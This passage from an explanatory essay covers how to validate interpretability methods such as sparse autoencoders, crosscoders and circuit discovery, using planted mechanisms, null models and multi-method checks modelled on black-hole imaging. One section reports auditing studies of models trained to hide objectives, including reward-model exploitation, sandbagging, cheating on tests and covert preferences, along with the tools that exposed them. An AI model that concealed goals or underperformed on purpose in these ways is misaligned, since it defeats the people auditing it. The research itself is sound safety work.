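Reconstruction and the accuracy of detecting a concept from a single feature were both nearly as good with much less data. So the claim that one SAE feature is enough to detect a concept can hold even when few features match, though the features used for detection may have been among the few that did.

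Even these match rates may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs, and in two of them the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries (such as feature 2782 with feature 2782). That would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection in which every SAE used the same seed. The shared seed probably contributed to the good matches that other researchers had reported between its SAEs on neighbouring layers.

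### When the conclusion changes

Sometimes a second method gives a different answer to the original question. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the SAE features most aligned with a successful probe are the ones that determine the network's answers, using Gemma 2 9B under instructions to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly.

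The researchers ranked the SAE features by alignment with the probe and then by estimated effect on the answer. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both measures changed 13% of answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements not used in the rankings, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Some gap was also expected, because the researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their estimated effect. Features aligned with the probe matter more than random ones, but alignment is a poor guide to which features matter most.

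Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar conflict over two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases they tested, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to text containing the phrase. For single neurons in the same model, the figure was close to zero. A researcher looking for a unit for a particular phrase would therefore usually find one in the transcoder but not among the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network really represents these phrases as separate features.

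The clearest reversal comes from research on what chat training adds to a language model. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, with one shared list of feature strengths and a separate set of directions for each model. If a feature's direction has length zero in the original model, the feature looks like a concept that chat training created. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found 3,176 of these "chat-only" features, most of which were not specific to the chat model.

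The L1 shrinkage described earlier explains part of the mistake. Suppose a concept contributes 10 to the chat model's activation and 0.8 to the original model's. With λ = 2, the penalty reduces these to 9 and 0, so a concept that both models have looks new in the chat model. In other cases, the crosscoder had rebuilt the original model's version of the concept from other features. Minder and colleagues detected both problems by measuring how well each supposedly new feature explained the original model's activations. When they replaced L1 with BatchTopK, most of the chat-only features passed this test.

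Comparing only behaviour would have missed that the two crosscoders differed in which concepts they identified as new. Minder and colleagues added each crosscoder's features to the original model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With either crosscoder, this closed 78% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens they measured, and 59% over whole responses.

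Retraining the L1 crosscoder with another seed would probably not have exposed the mistake either, because the L1 penalty shrinks weak contributions in every run. L1 crosscoders trained independently by other researchers had similar problems. L1 was also the most repeatable variant in the GPT-2 comparison, so a researcher who trusted high match rates could easily have preferred the method that gave the wrong answer. Close agreement between L1 runs is evidence against an unlucky seed, but it is almost no evidence against errors caused by the penalty.

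## Testing interpretability methods where the answer is known

A test with a known answer can expose an error like the L1 crosscoder's, which repetition can't. The EHT collaboration ran its imaging scripts on sources it had made itself, and interpretability researchers can likewise test their methods on networks whose mechanism they chose in advance.

A failure is hard to interpret when the right answer is unknown. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for a part of Llama-3.1 8B that keeps track of the carried 1 in two-digit addition, as part of *MIB*, a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on shared tasks. If they had found it, copying its activation from a sum with no carry into 17 + 25 should have changed the answer from 42 to 32. Their best method predicted the result of such swaps 54% of the time on average, and 65% in the best layer. Either the method missed the variable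 or the model adds in some other way. In a network with a planted carry variable, only the first explanation would be possible.

### Networks with a built-in circuit

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. In the compiled network, an MLP block marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. For the input "xacx", the results are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions, so researchers know exactly where the network represents each one.

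Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, unlike in ordinary networks, so a method might find the circuit simply because there is little else to find. They trained a more realistic set of 86 transformers, 85 on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of choosing which name completes a sentence.

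Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of the program to a component of a new transformer. Training penalised wrong answers, and also any difference between the network's output and the program's when they replaced a step's value in both with its value on another input. Networks trained this way still used components with no assigned step to help compute the answer, so the researchers added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped the activations of one of those components.

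Gupta and colleagues then tested five circuit discovery methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Plain EAP did poorly, but it depends on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because training had continued until the networks matched the programs perfectly. Its low score may therefore be due mostly to how the networks were made, and may not predict how EAP would do on an ordinary network.

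The networks resemble ordinary ones in the distribution of their weights and in how their accuracy changes as ACDC removes more components. But each performs only one small task, and the IOI network has 24 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero, components outside the circuit also affected the output, so the "known" circuit may not be the whole mechanism. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, because a method that fails on such simple networks is unlikely to work on large ones. That reasoning is mostly right, although EAP may be an exception.

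Mueller and colleagues trained another network with a known IOI circuit and ran more methods on it. They measured recovery as the chance that a method scores a true edge above a false one, so guessing should give about 0.5. They also tested the methods on GPT-2 small. Its true circuit is unknown, so they measured how far the behaviour of each method's circuit was from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes.

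| Method | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact effect of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

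Measuring the exact effect of each edge gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the network with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, or that testing edges separately misses their combined effects. The two columns also come from different networks, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a researcher with only the right-hand column would have chosen a method that failed the one test with a known answer.

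Methods that resemble the test also have an advantage in the right-hand column. Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit by replacing activations with those from another input, and the version of EAP that uses the same replacement did about ten times better than the version that uses averages. On the known circuit, the version that uses averages did slightly better.

### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

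In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness score itself. They replaced some components of known circuits with the same number of others, then compared circuits of equal size. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also reproduced more of the network's answers on new prompts.

With activations from other prompts as replacements, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher in 0.7 to 16.3% of pairs, depending on which of ten InterpBench networks was tested. The mistakes were usually small, with an average loss of less than 3 percentage points on eight of the ten networks. Replacing activations with zero gave much worse results. On one network, altered circuits scored higher than the built-in one in 72% of comparisons, and those altered circuits reproduced 61 percentage points fewer answers on average.

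Geng and colleagues argue that the replacement values disturb the circuit, so a circuit's score depends partly on how well it withstands the disturbance. In 100 selected cases they restored some of the network's original signals, and the better circuit then scored higher in 96. This is good evidence that the disturbance contributes to the mistakes, but it doesn't estimate how often. Their standard for the better circuit is also limited, because it measures how many answers a circuit reproduces when activations from other prompts replace everything outside it, not how many of the true edges it contains.

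*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, found that combining several circuit discovery methods worked particularly well, as did removing components with unstable effects. But the competition ranked circuits by faithfulness, so the result doesn't show that combining methods recovers more of the true circuit.

Finding the circuit is only part of an explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test whether AI agents can describe what a circuit's components do, which earlier benchmarks with known circuits did not measure.

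### Planted features

Researchers can also test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features that they put into the data themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations with 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which a researcher studying a real network would not know.

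When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other variants explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200.

In real networks some features are far more common than others, so Korznikov and colleagues also tried frequencies from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000. All four variants now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

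A good fit is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Three of the four variants would have failed a rule like the EHT's, which also required recovery of known sources, even though they fit the data about as well as TopK in the second experiment. Passing it would not prove that TopK works on language models, because the artificial features had random directions and switched on independently of one another, which may not be true of real features.

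### Networks that have learned nothing

If a method gives the same result for a network with random weights as for a trained one, that result can't be evidence of what training produced.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for methods that highlight the important parts of an input. If a network computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient must change when the weights do. The researchers randomised the weights of real image networks, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and compared the maps before and after. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were insensitive to the weights. It also describes a second test, which compares a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled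 labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images and the task, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the method is faulty. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the right object for each network and gave a different map for a random network. If an image contains only one object, a map may highlight that object whatever the network has learned, and the original test can't distinguish this from a fault in the method.

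Passing the test can also be misleading. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that the test favours noisy maps, because noise changes whenever the weights do. A method that returned random dots would pass. The test is therefore useful for finding methods that ignore the network, but it is a poor way to rank the others.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature. The model then used the description to judge whether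 highlighted words in other examples activated the feature.

The scores for trained and random networks were very similar in the largest model, but in the smallest, the random networks scored lower. Heap and colleagues also included a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the network received no consistent information about words. Those scores were close to chance. The scoring can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it often can't distinguish structure the network learned from structure already in the text.

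That distinction is the main objection to treating the result as a failure of SAEs. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. A feature that an SAE finds for a particular word in a random network may therefore be an accurate description of that network. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. In the later layers of trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words, while features in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. The description score did not reflect this difference.

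Retraining SAEs with new seeds is a better test than scoring feature descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The features got high description scores but did not reappear across seeds, whereas many features of the trained GPT-2 did reappear. This is discriminant validation for the seed test and a reason to give a high match rate more weight than a good description.

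Korznikov and colleagues used a different null model, in which they left the language model unchanged and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, and another did the same to the encoder weights, which determine when a feature switches on. A third let the directions move, but only while their cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for normal SAEs on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model's output.

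The third version is a lenient null model, though, because it leaves a lot of room for learning. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, so a feature that starts at right angles to a useful direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The scores are still weak evidence that an SAE found the network's own features, because an SAE that had to stay near random directions could score almost as well.

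### Blind searches for a hidden behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams of people looked for an objective that the organisers had trained into a language model. The objective was to score well with reward models, the networks that grade an AI system's answers during training, and the organisers had also trained the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

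*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams inspected active SAE features as one of several techniques. Other techniques from the same project did not require access to the model's internals. One made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information it has learned to withhold as an assistant. Because the teams had several techniques, their success is stronger evidence for the investigation as a whole than for SAEs.

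The auditing game resembles the EHT's imaging challenges more than its blind work on M87*. Nobody knew what M87* looked like, so the collaboration could only compare the four teams' images with one another. The game's organisers know the answer, so they can mark each team right or wrong even if all the teams agree. But four teams investigating one model are a small sample, and people who have learned the answer can't play again.

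Auditors may also differ in their access to the model, whereas the EHT teams all worked from the same data. One auditor may have only a chat window while another can read every activation. Sheshadri and colleagues describe another 2025 game, in which auditors without access to the internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. When teams differ in both access and method, a team's success can't be credited to its method alone.

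Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the search and change one tool at a time. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to teach each behaviour, documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and two methods to train the model not to confess. Combining these gave 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

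| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that did use them raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs helped little overall, but for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8. Choosing the first words of the reply, with help from the second model, raised them to 15.

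These figures depend on the agent as well as the tool. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found a feature for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the behaviour. *Pando* (2026) uses a more controlled design, training language models to make yes-or-no decisions by following a known decision tree based on ten pieces of information. Every agent sees the same ten inputs and the model's answers, and some also receive an interpretability method's output for those inputs. The agents then predict the model's decisions on new inputs, so the comparison isolates what the method adds.

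All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so it doesn't measure false alarms and has no equivalent of the snowman in the EHT's imaging challenges. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test that included a model with no planted behaviour, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the model's transcripts and had to identify a hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. In 49% of cases with one system prompt and 53% with another, it correctly concluded that there was none.

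Because the auditor's false alarm rate was about one half, its bare claim that a model has a hidden quirk favours a quirk by about 2 to 1 at most, which is no better than a signal from Staley's noisy particle detector. A specific description of the quirk would be stronger evidence, because the main false alarm was a vague, harmless-sounding goal that could fit almost any model. The auditor in this test read only text, so an auditor that reads activations could have a higher or lower false alarm rate.

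### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The EHT collaboration chose synthetic sources whose visibility amplitudes resembled those of M87*. Szablewski and colleagues used a similar control for planted behaviours. They trained small models, of about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

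The models were still not equally easy to investigate. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the correct quirk 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues then trained new models on the outputs of the first ones. The new models showed the quirk about as often, but the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%. The rate was 10.8% for models that had acquired the quirk as part of ordinary training to follow human preferences, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

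A tool's score can depend more on how researchers planted the behaviour than on how well the tool works. The ranking of training methods by ease of investigation also changed between quirks, tools and base models, so no simple correction will make the scores comparable. The tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with its original version, which an auditor of a real system may not have. Szablewski and colleagues got so little useful signal from SAEs that they left them out of the main results.

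*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. The EHT collaboration had an easier version of this problem, because it could calculate what its telescopes would record from any source and compare that with the real data. Interpretability researchers can match how often two models show a behaviour, but they have no comparable way to check that a planted behaviour has the same internal form as a natural one. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways. This would expose tools that work on only one kind of planted behaviour, though natural behaviours could still differ from all the planted ones.

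## Running a multi-pipeline check on an interpretability claim

Testing a method on planted mechanisms can show that it is unreliable, but not how an ordinary network works. To study an ordinary network, researchers could do what the EHT collaboration did with M87*: screen several methods, run them all on the real target, and trust the features they agree on. Nobody appears to have published a multi-method interpretability procedure modeled on black hole imaging.

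The closest work, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), is about using AI in astronomy rather than applying astronomy's methods to AI. It asks when astronomers can trust an image made by a neural network that nobody understands. Doboszewski and Elder require diverse training data and a running record of possible biases. Astronomers must also test the network on cases where they know the answer or, where they don't, check that independent methods agree with it. If these conditions hold, they see little need to make the network interpretable.

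This doesn't make interpretability unnecessary, because people who study a language model's mechanism want to understand how it works inside, not only to get reliable output. But the same conditions can apply to the interpretability method. An SAE is also a trained network whose output researchers have to judge, and they can do that using planted mechanisms, where they know the answer.

Other work has borrowed from different fields. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws mainly on neuroscience, Mahale on psychology, and Lin and Liu's *Position* (2026) on econometrics. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) connects interpretability with astronomy differently, by studying the inside of a network built for astronomy. A multi-pipeline check for neural networks is therefore still a proposal. Most of its parts exist, but nobody has tested them together.

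### Where the two problems differ

Researchers who have a network's weights can read every activation, change any of them and run the network again. This allows causal tests, such as ablation, that astronomers can't do on M87* because they can only record the light that reaches them.

In other ways the astronomers have the easier problem. The Fourier relation fixes the visibilities that any proposed image of M87* would produce, so they can compare every image with the same data in the same way. The statement "these 20 heads identify the indirect object" doesn't predict any number until a researcher chooses the prompts, the replacement activations and the score. *Dead Salmons* suggests that researchers treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, and specify which questions it should answer, what form it can take and how to measure its errors. That would make explanations easier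 to compare, but researchers would still have to choose how to get testable predictions from them.

Interpretability also has no established equivalent of closure quantities, in which station errors cancel. There is no known way to cancel the errors from a poor choice of replacement activation. Averaging the results for zero, mean and swapped activations may not remove the bias, so researchers have to vary the choice and see how much the results differ.

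Unlike M87*, a network can also have several correct descriptions, for example one in terms of attention heads and a finer one in terms of neurons. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but propose different computations. Even then, both could be correct if the network has redundant pathways. This makes disagreement between methods harder to interpret than disagreement between images.

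### State the claim and list the assumptions

The check should start with a claim that a computer could mark true or false. "The late layers handle names" is too vague. This invented claim would work: on the indirect object task, the heads in GPT-2 small's last four layers account for more than half of the total effect of all its heads.

The researcher also has to decide how strong the claim is. Judea Pearl's causal ladder distinguishes associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses this ladder to compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. The claim about GPT-2's heads is about the effects of interventions, so a probe that only reads activations can't support it.

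The precise version of a claim may leave out what the researcher most wanted to know. But if two people look at the same circuit and disagree about whether it fits the claim, the wording is still too loose. Mahale avoided such disagreements by using a fixed program to turn circuits into statements. A language model could also have done this, but variation in its output would have been mixed with variation among the circuits.

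The next step is to list the assumptions behind each method, as Lin and Liu do for four kinds of method. The table lists assumptions for three ways of testing the claim about GPT-2's heads. Some are adapted from Lin and Liu, and others are added here.

| Assumption | Exact ablation of each edge | EAP-IG | Ablation of transcoder features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompts represent the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
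| The score M reflects the behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replacing an activation doesn't switch on a dormant pathway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing parts one at a time is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradients at a few points give the effect of a large change | No | Yes | No |
| The learned features are the network's own | No | No | Yes |

The three methods look different but share four of the six assumptions. For instance, if the right name came first in every prompt, all three might find a mechanism for copying the first name. A second set of prompts would guard against this better than a fourth method.

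The list should also record where each method's settings came from. Doboszewski and Elder discuss PRIMO, an imaging method that learns from simulated black holes and has produced a sharper image of M87*. Its simulations assumed a black hole mass that came partly from the EHT's 2019 result, so agreement between PRIMO and the earlier images is not fully independent evidence.

Writing such a list takes no computing time, but few papers seem to include one. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support causal claims without stating those assumptions separately. They report the same absence in an audit of 30 papers, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts, so the audit is weak evidence about the main texts.

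If every row of the table says "yes" for every method, the researcher has several versions of one method and needs to find another.

### Fix the settings and the decision rule

Before running anything on the real network, the researcher should choose the grid of settings and decide what result would count as support. Otherwise, the researcher could easily drop an inconvenient setting and find a good reason afterwards. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Five choices with four options each give 4⁵ = 1,024 specifications per method, and a sixth such choice raises this to 4,096.

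Mahale's study is a good model for this step. Mahale fixed the plan in advance, wrote abstracts for both possible outcomes, kept a dated record of every deviation, and reported the option that crashed instead of repairing it.

Mahale's decision rule accepts a statement if

share of specifications that give the statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerance for disagreement. The loosest tolerance in the plan was 0.20, which requires a share of 80%. The most common statement had 41.1%, so it failed easily.

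This rule has the same weakness as counting images in a Top Set, because the share depends on how many specifications each option contributes. One evaluation metric supplied more than half of Mahale's final set. Applying the rule to each method separately would be safer. For the claim about GPT-2's heads, the researcher could require support from at least 80% of each method's surviving specifications. If removing a single option from the grid changes the verdict, the verdict depends too much on how the researcher built the grid.

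### Screen the settings and keep the analysts blind

Researchers should then run each specification on networks with a planted mechanism and on null models that lack it. *Dead Salmons* lists several null models, including a network with random weights, a network with one block reset, a random rotation of the activations and a partly trained version of the same network. These test different things, so researchers have to choose which to use. Resetting one block, for example, tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned.

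A result on the real network should be compared with the result on the null model as well as with chance. *Dead Salmons* illustrates this with BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier could still predict from the activations, to some extent, whether a review was positive. Beating chance is therefore poor evidence that training created a representation of sentiment.

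Screening takes a lot of work because someone has to build and train the test networks. Success on one kind of network also may not carry over to another. Doboszewski and Elder describe a similar failure in cosmology, where a machine learning model could estimate the density of matter in the universe to within about 10% from a single simulated galaxy but failed on galaxies from a different simulation. This is another reason to plant mechanisms in more than one way. If completely different settings pass when the planting method changes, passing gives little reason to trust those settings on an ordinary network.

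After screening, separate teams should analyse the real network without seeing one another's results. *Dead Salmons* cites a neuroscience study in which groups given the same dataset and question reached different results, so the teams may well disagree. This takes more effort than a single analysis because several teams do the same work.

Interpretability researchers could also hide which network is the real one. A network with random weights would be a poor decoy because its output is gibberish. A version saved before the network learned the task would be harder to spot, provided the teams don't see how well it performs. The organisers could test the blinding by asking each team to guess which network is the decoy, and the blinding has failed if the teams usually guess right.

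### Compare one feature at a time

Methods can agree on one feature and disagree on another, so a single overlap score is not enough to compare them. The EHT's pipelines agreed on the ring's diameter but not its width. For GPT-2, three methods might agree that late layers matter most but disagree about which attention heads are responsible for the behavior.

Pooling the specifications can also hide a disagreement. Suppose the three EHT pipelines were used to look for a bright spot at one place on the ring. The sizes of the Top Sets are real, but the detection rates here are invented.

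| Pipeline | Surviving specifications | Share showing the feature | Number showing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIFMAP | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| eht-imaging | 1,572 | 95% | 1,493 |
| SMILI | 529 | 90% | 476 |
| Pooled | 2,131 | 93% | 1,975 |

Four-fifths of the DIFMAP images lack the feature, but the pooled figure of 93% still looks like near-unanimous support because DIFMAP hardly affects the total. The pooled share would be 92.4% if none of the DIFMAP images had the feature and 93.8% if all of them did.

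Giving each pipeline equal weight lowers the figure to (20 + 95 + 90) ÷ 3 ≈ 68%. That is less misleading, but three pipelines that each found the feature in 68% of their images would produce the same average, so the researcher should report all three rates.

A low rate isn't necessarily evidence against the feature, because the method may be bad at detecting it. For example, DIFMAP's usual blur hid the ring in the simulated black hole. The screening tests can help interpret the rate. Suppose DIFMAP's surviving settings found a planted spot 25% of the time and reported one 2% of the time when there was none. A rate of 20% on M87* would then favour a real spot. If the figures were 90% and 15%, the same 20% would count against it. The researcher can't treat the 30 specifications as 30 independent trials, since they share most of their assumptions.

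If a disagreement remains, the remedy depends on the cause. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail:

- The estimate is noisy. More prompts should help.
- No explanation of the permitted kind fits the network well, so the researcher needs to allow other kinds.
- Several explanations fit equally well. More data of the same kind won't choose between them, but a more targeted intervention might.
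- The method measures something other than what the claim is about, as when a researcher uses a probe to support a causal claim.

Comparing methods feature by feature takes more work than calculating a single score, partly because the researcher must translate each method's output into the same terms. If the conclusion depends on how the researcher translates the outputs, the methods do not really agree.

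### CIRCUS: counting how often an edge survives

Two tools from early 2026 automate part of the comparison. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, starts with an attribution graph, a map of how transcoder features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. These graphs are large, so researchers prune them with one threshold for features and another for edges. CIRCUS prunes the same graph with B different pairs of thresholds and gives each edge e the score

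s(e) = number of settings that keep e ÷ B

An edge that survives seven of nine settings scores 0.78. Parekh calls edges that score 1 the core, those that score at least 0.5 but less than 1 contingent, and the rest noise.

If each setting is just a stricter version of the last, the edges that survive all of them are the edges that survive the strictest, and the other settings add nothing. Parekh found this with three such settings on Gemma 2 2B, where the core matched the circuit from a single setting on all 50 prompts. Parekh's solution was to combine a strict threshold for features with a loose one for edges, and vice versa. With nine settings of this kind, the core matched a single setting's circuit on only 8 of the 50 prompts, and on none of 20 prompts for Llama 3.2 1B.

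The best evidence for CIRCUS comes from an intervention on 20 prompts. Parekh replaced the core features' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for the same number of random features and 1.6 for features with similar influence. Replacing every feature that survived any setting gave a shift of 34.2, so the core's shift was 57% as large. This is good evidence that the core features matter, but it is less informative about the edges, which are what CIRCUS scores. The rank correlation between an edge's score and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

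Some of the other results are hard to reconcile with one another. Parekh defines "influence retained" as the share of the graph's total edge weight that a circuit keeps. The cores for Gemma retained about 81%, although they were about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived any setting. A random fortieth of those edges should retain only about 2.5% of their weight, so the cores should have beaten random edges on all 50 prompts, but they did so on only 37. The published scores don't seem to follow the published definition, and the scores are poor evidence for the method until someone explains the difference.

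CIRCUS adds just 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%, to the time needed to make the graph, but it varies only the pruning thresholds. All the settings use the same transcoder and the same estimated effects, so an error in either would appear in every version of the circuit. In the EHT's terms, CIRCUS surveys a few settings within one pipeline. An edge can also score below 0.5 simply because most of the chosen settings were strict, so the label "noise" is too strong. Parekh tested CIRCUS only on short factual prompts and small models.

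### Certified Circuits: guarantees against changes in the data

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) vary the examples instead of the thresholds. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, extract a circuit from what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs. If it is absent from more than a fraction τ, the method certifies that it is outside the circuit. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

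The guarantee comes from a short argument. Suppose someone changes r examples in the dataset. With probability pʳ, a random run deletes all of them, and the change makes no difference. A component's inclusion rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it started above τ, it will still appear in most runs as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

The largest whole number r that satisfies this is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p⌋

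For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 images that define a class.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged" after such a change, but they prove something weaker. A component's inclusion rate could fall from 0.96 to 0.56 when one image changes. The component would still appear in most runs but would no longer meet the 0.95 threshold, so it would drop out of the certified circuit.

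For GPT-2 small the guarantees look much stronger, with r as high as 59 on datasets of 100 prompts. Those results used p = 0.99, so runs kept one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰) would have kept none. The guarantee therefore depends on how the software handles an empty dataset, because an edge could reach an inclusion rate of 85%, the lowest threshold used, only if the software also included it in many of the empty runs.

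In ResNet-101, an image classifier, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70%. However, the full network scored only 78%, and the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. On photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%. The certified circuits often produce the right label where the full network doesn't, so they don't reproduce what the network does.

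The results of the text tests, run on GPT-2 small, are more convincing. On the standard prompts for three tasks, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38 to 75% fewer edges. On one task, they also scored higher (91% against 85%) when the researchers added distracting clauses to the prompts.

Certified Circuits takes less computation than 1,000 separate runs because the software can reuse its scores for each example. In one test on ResNet-101, certification took 2.4 times as long as extracting a single circuit. But it works with one discovery algorithm at a time, and an algorithm with a consistent bias would produce a circuit that is stable and certified but wrong. Researchers could use Certified Circuits to check each algorithm's sensitivity to the data and CIRCUS to check its sensitivity to pruning, but they would still have to compare different algorithms.

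### Report the shared detail and test it by intervention

The conclusion should include only the level of detail that all the methods support. The EHT collaboration did this by blurring the eht-imaging image by 17.1 µas and the SMILI image by 18.6 µas to match DIFMAP's 20 µas blur. Circuits have no natural equivalent of blurring, but a researcher can describe a circuit by its heads instead of its edges, or by groups of layers instead of heads. If the methods all show that GPT-2's late layers dominate but yield different heads, the report should name only the layers.

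Making a statement less detailed doesn't guarantee that specifications will agree on it. Mahale's least detailed statement had only two possible versions, and pairs of specifications still disagreed 39.5% of the time. The more common version had a 73% share, below the loosest requirement of 80%. A statement can also become so general that it is true of almost any network. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on the null models. If it produces the same version of the statement, they have removed too much detail.

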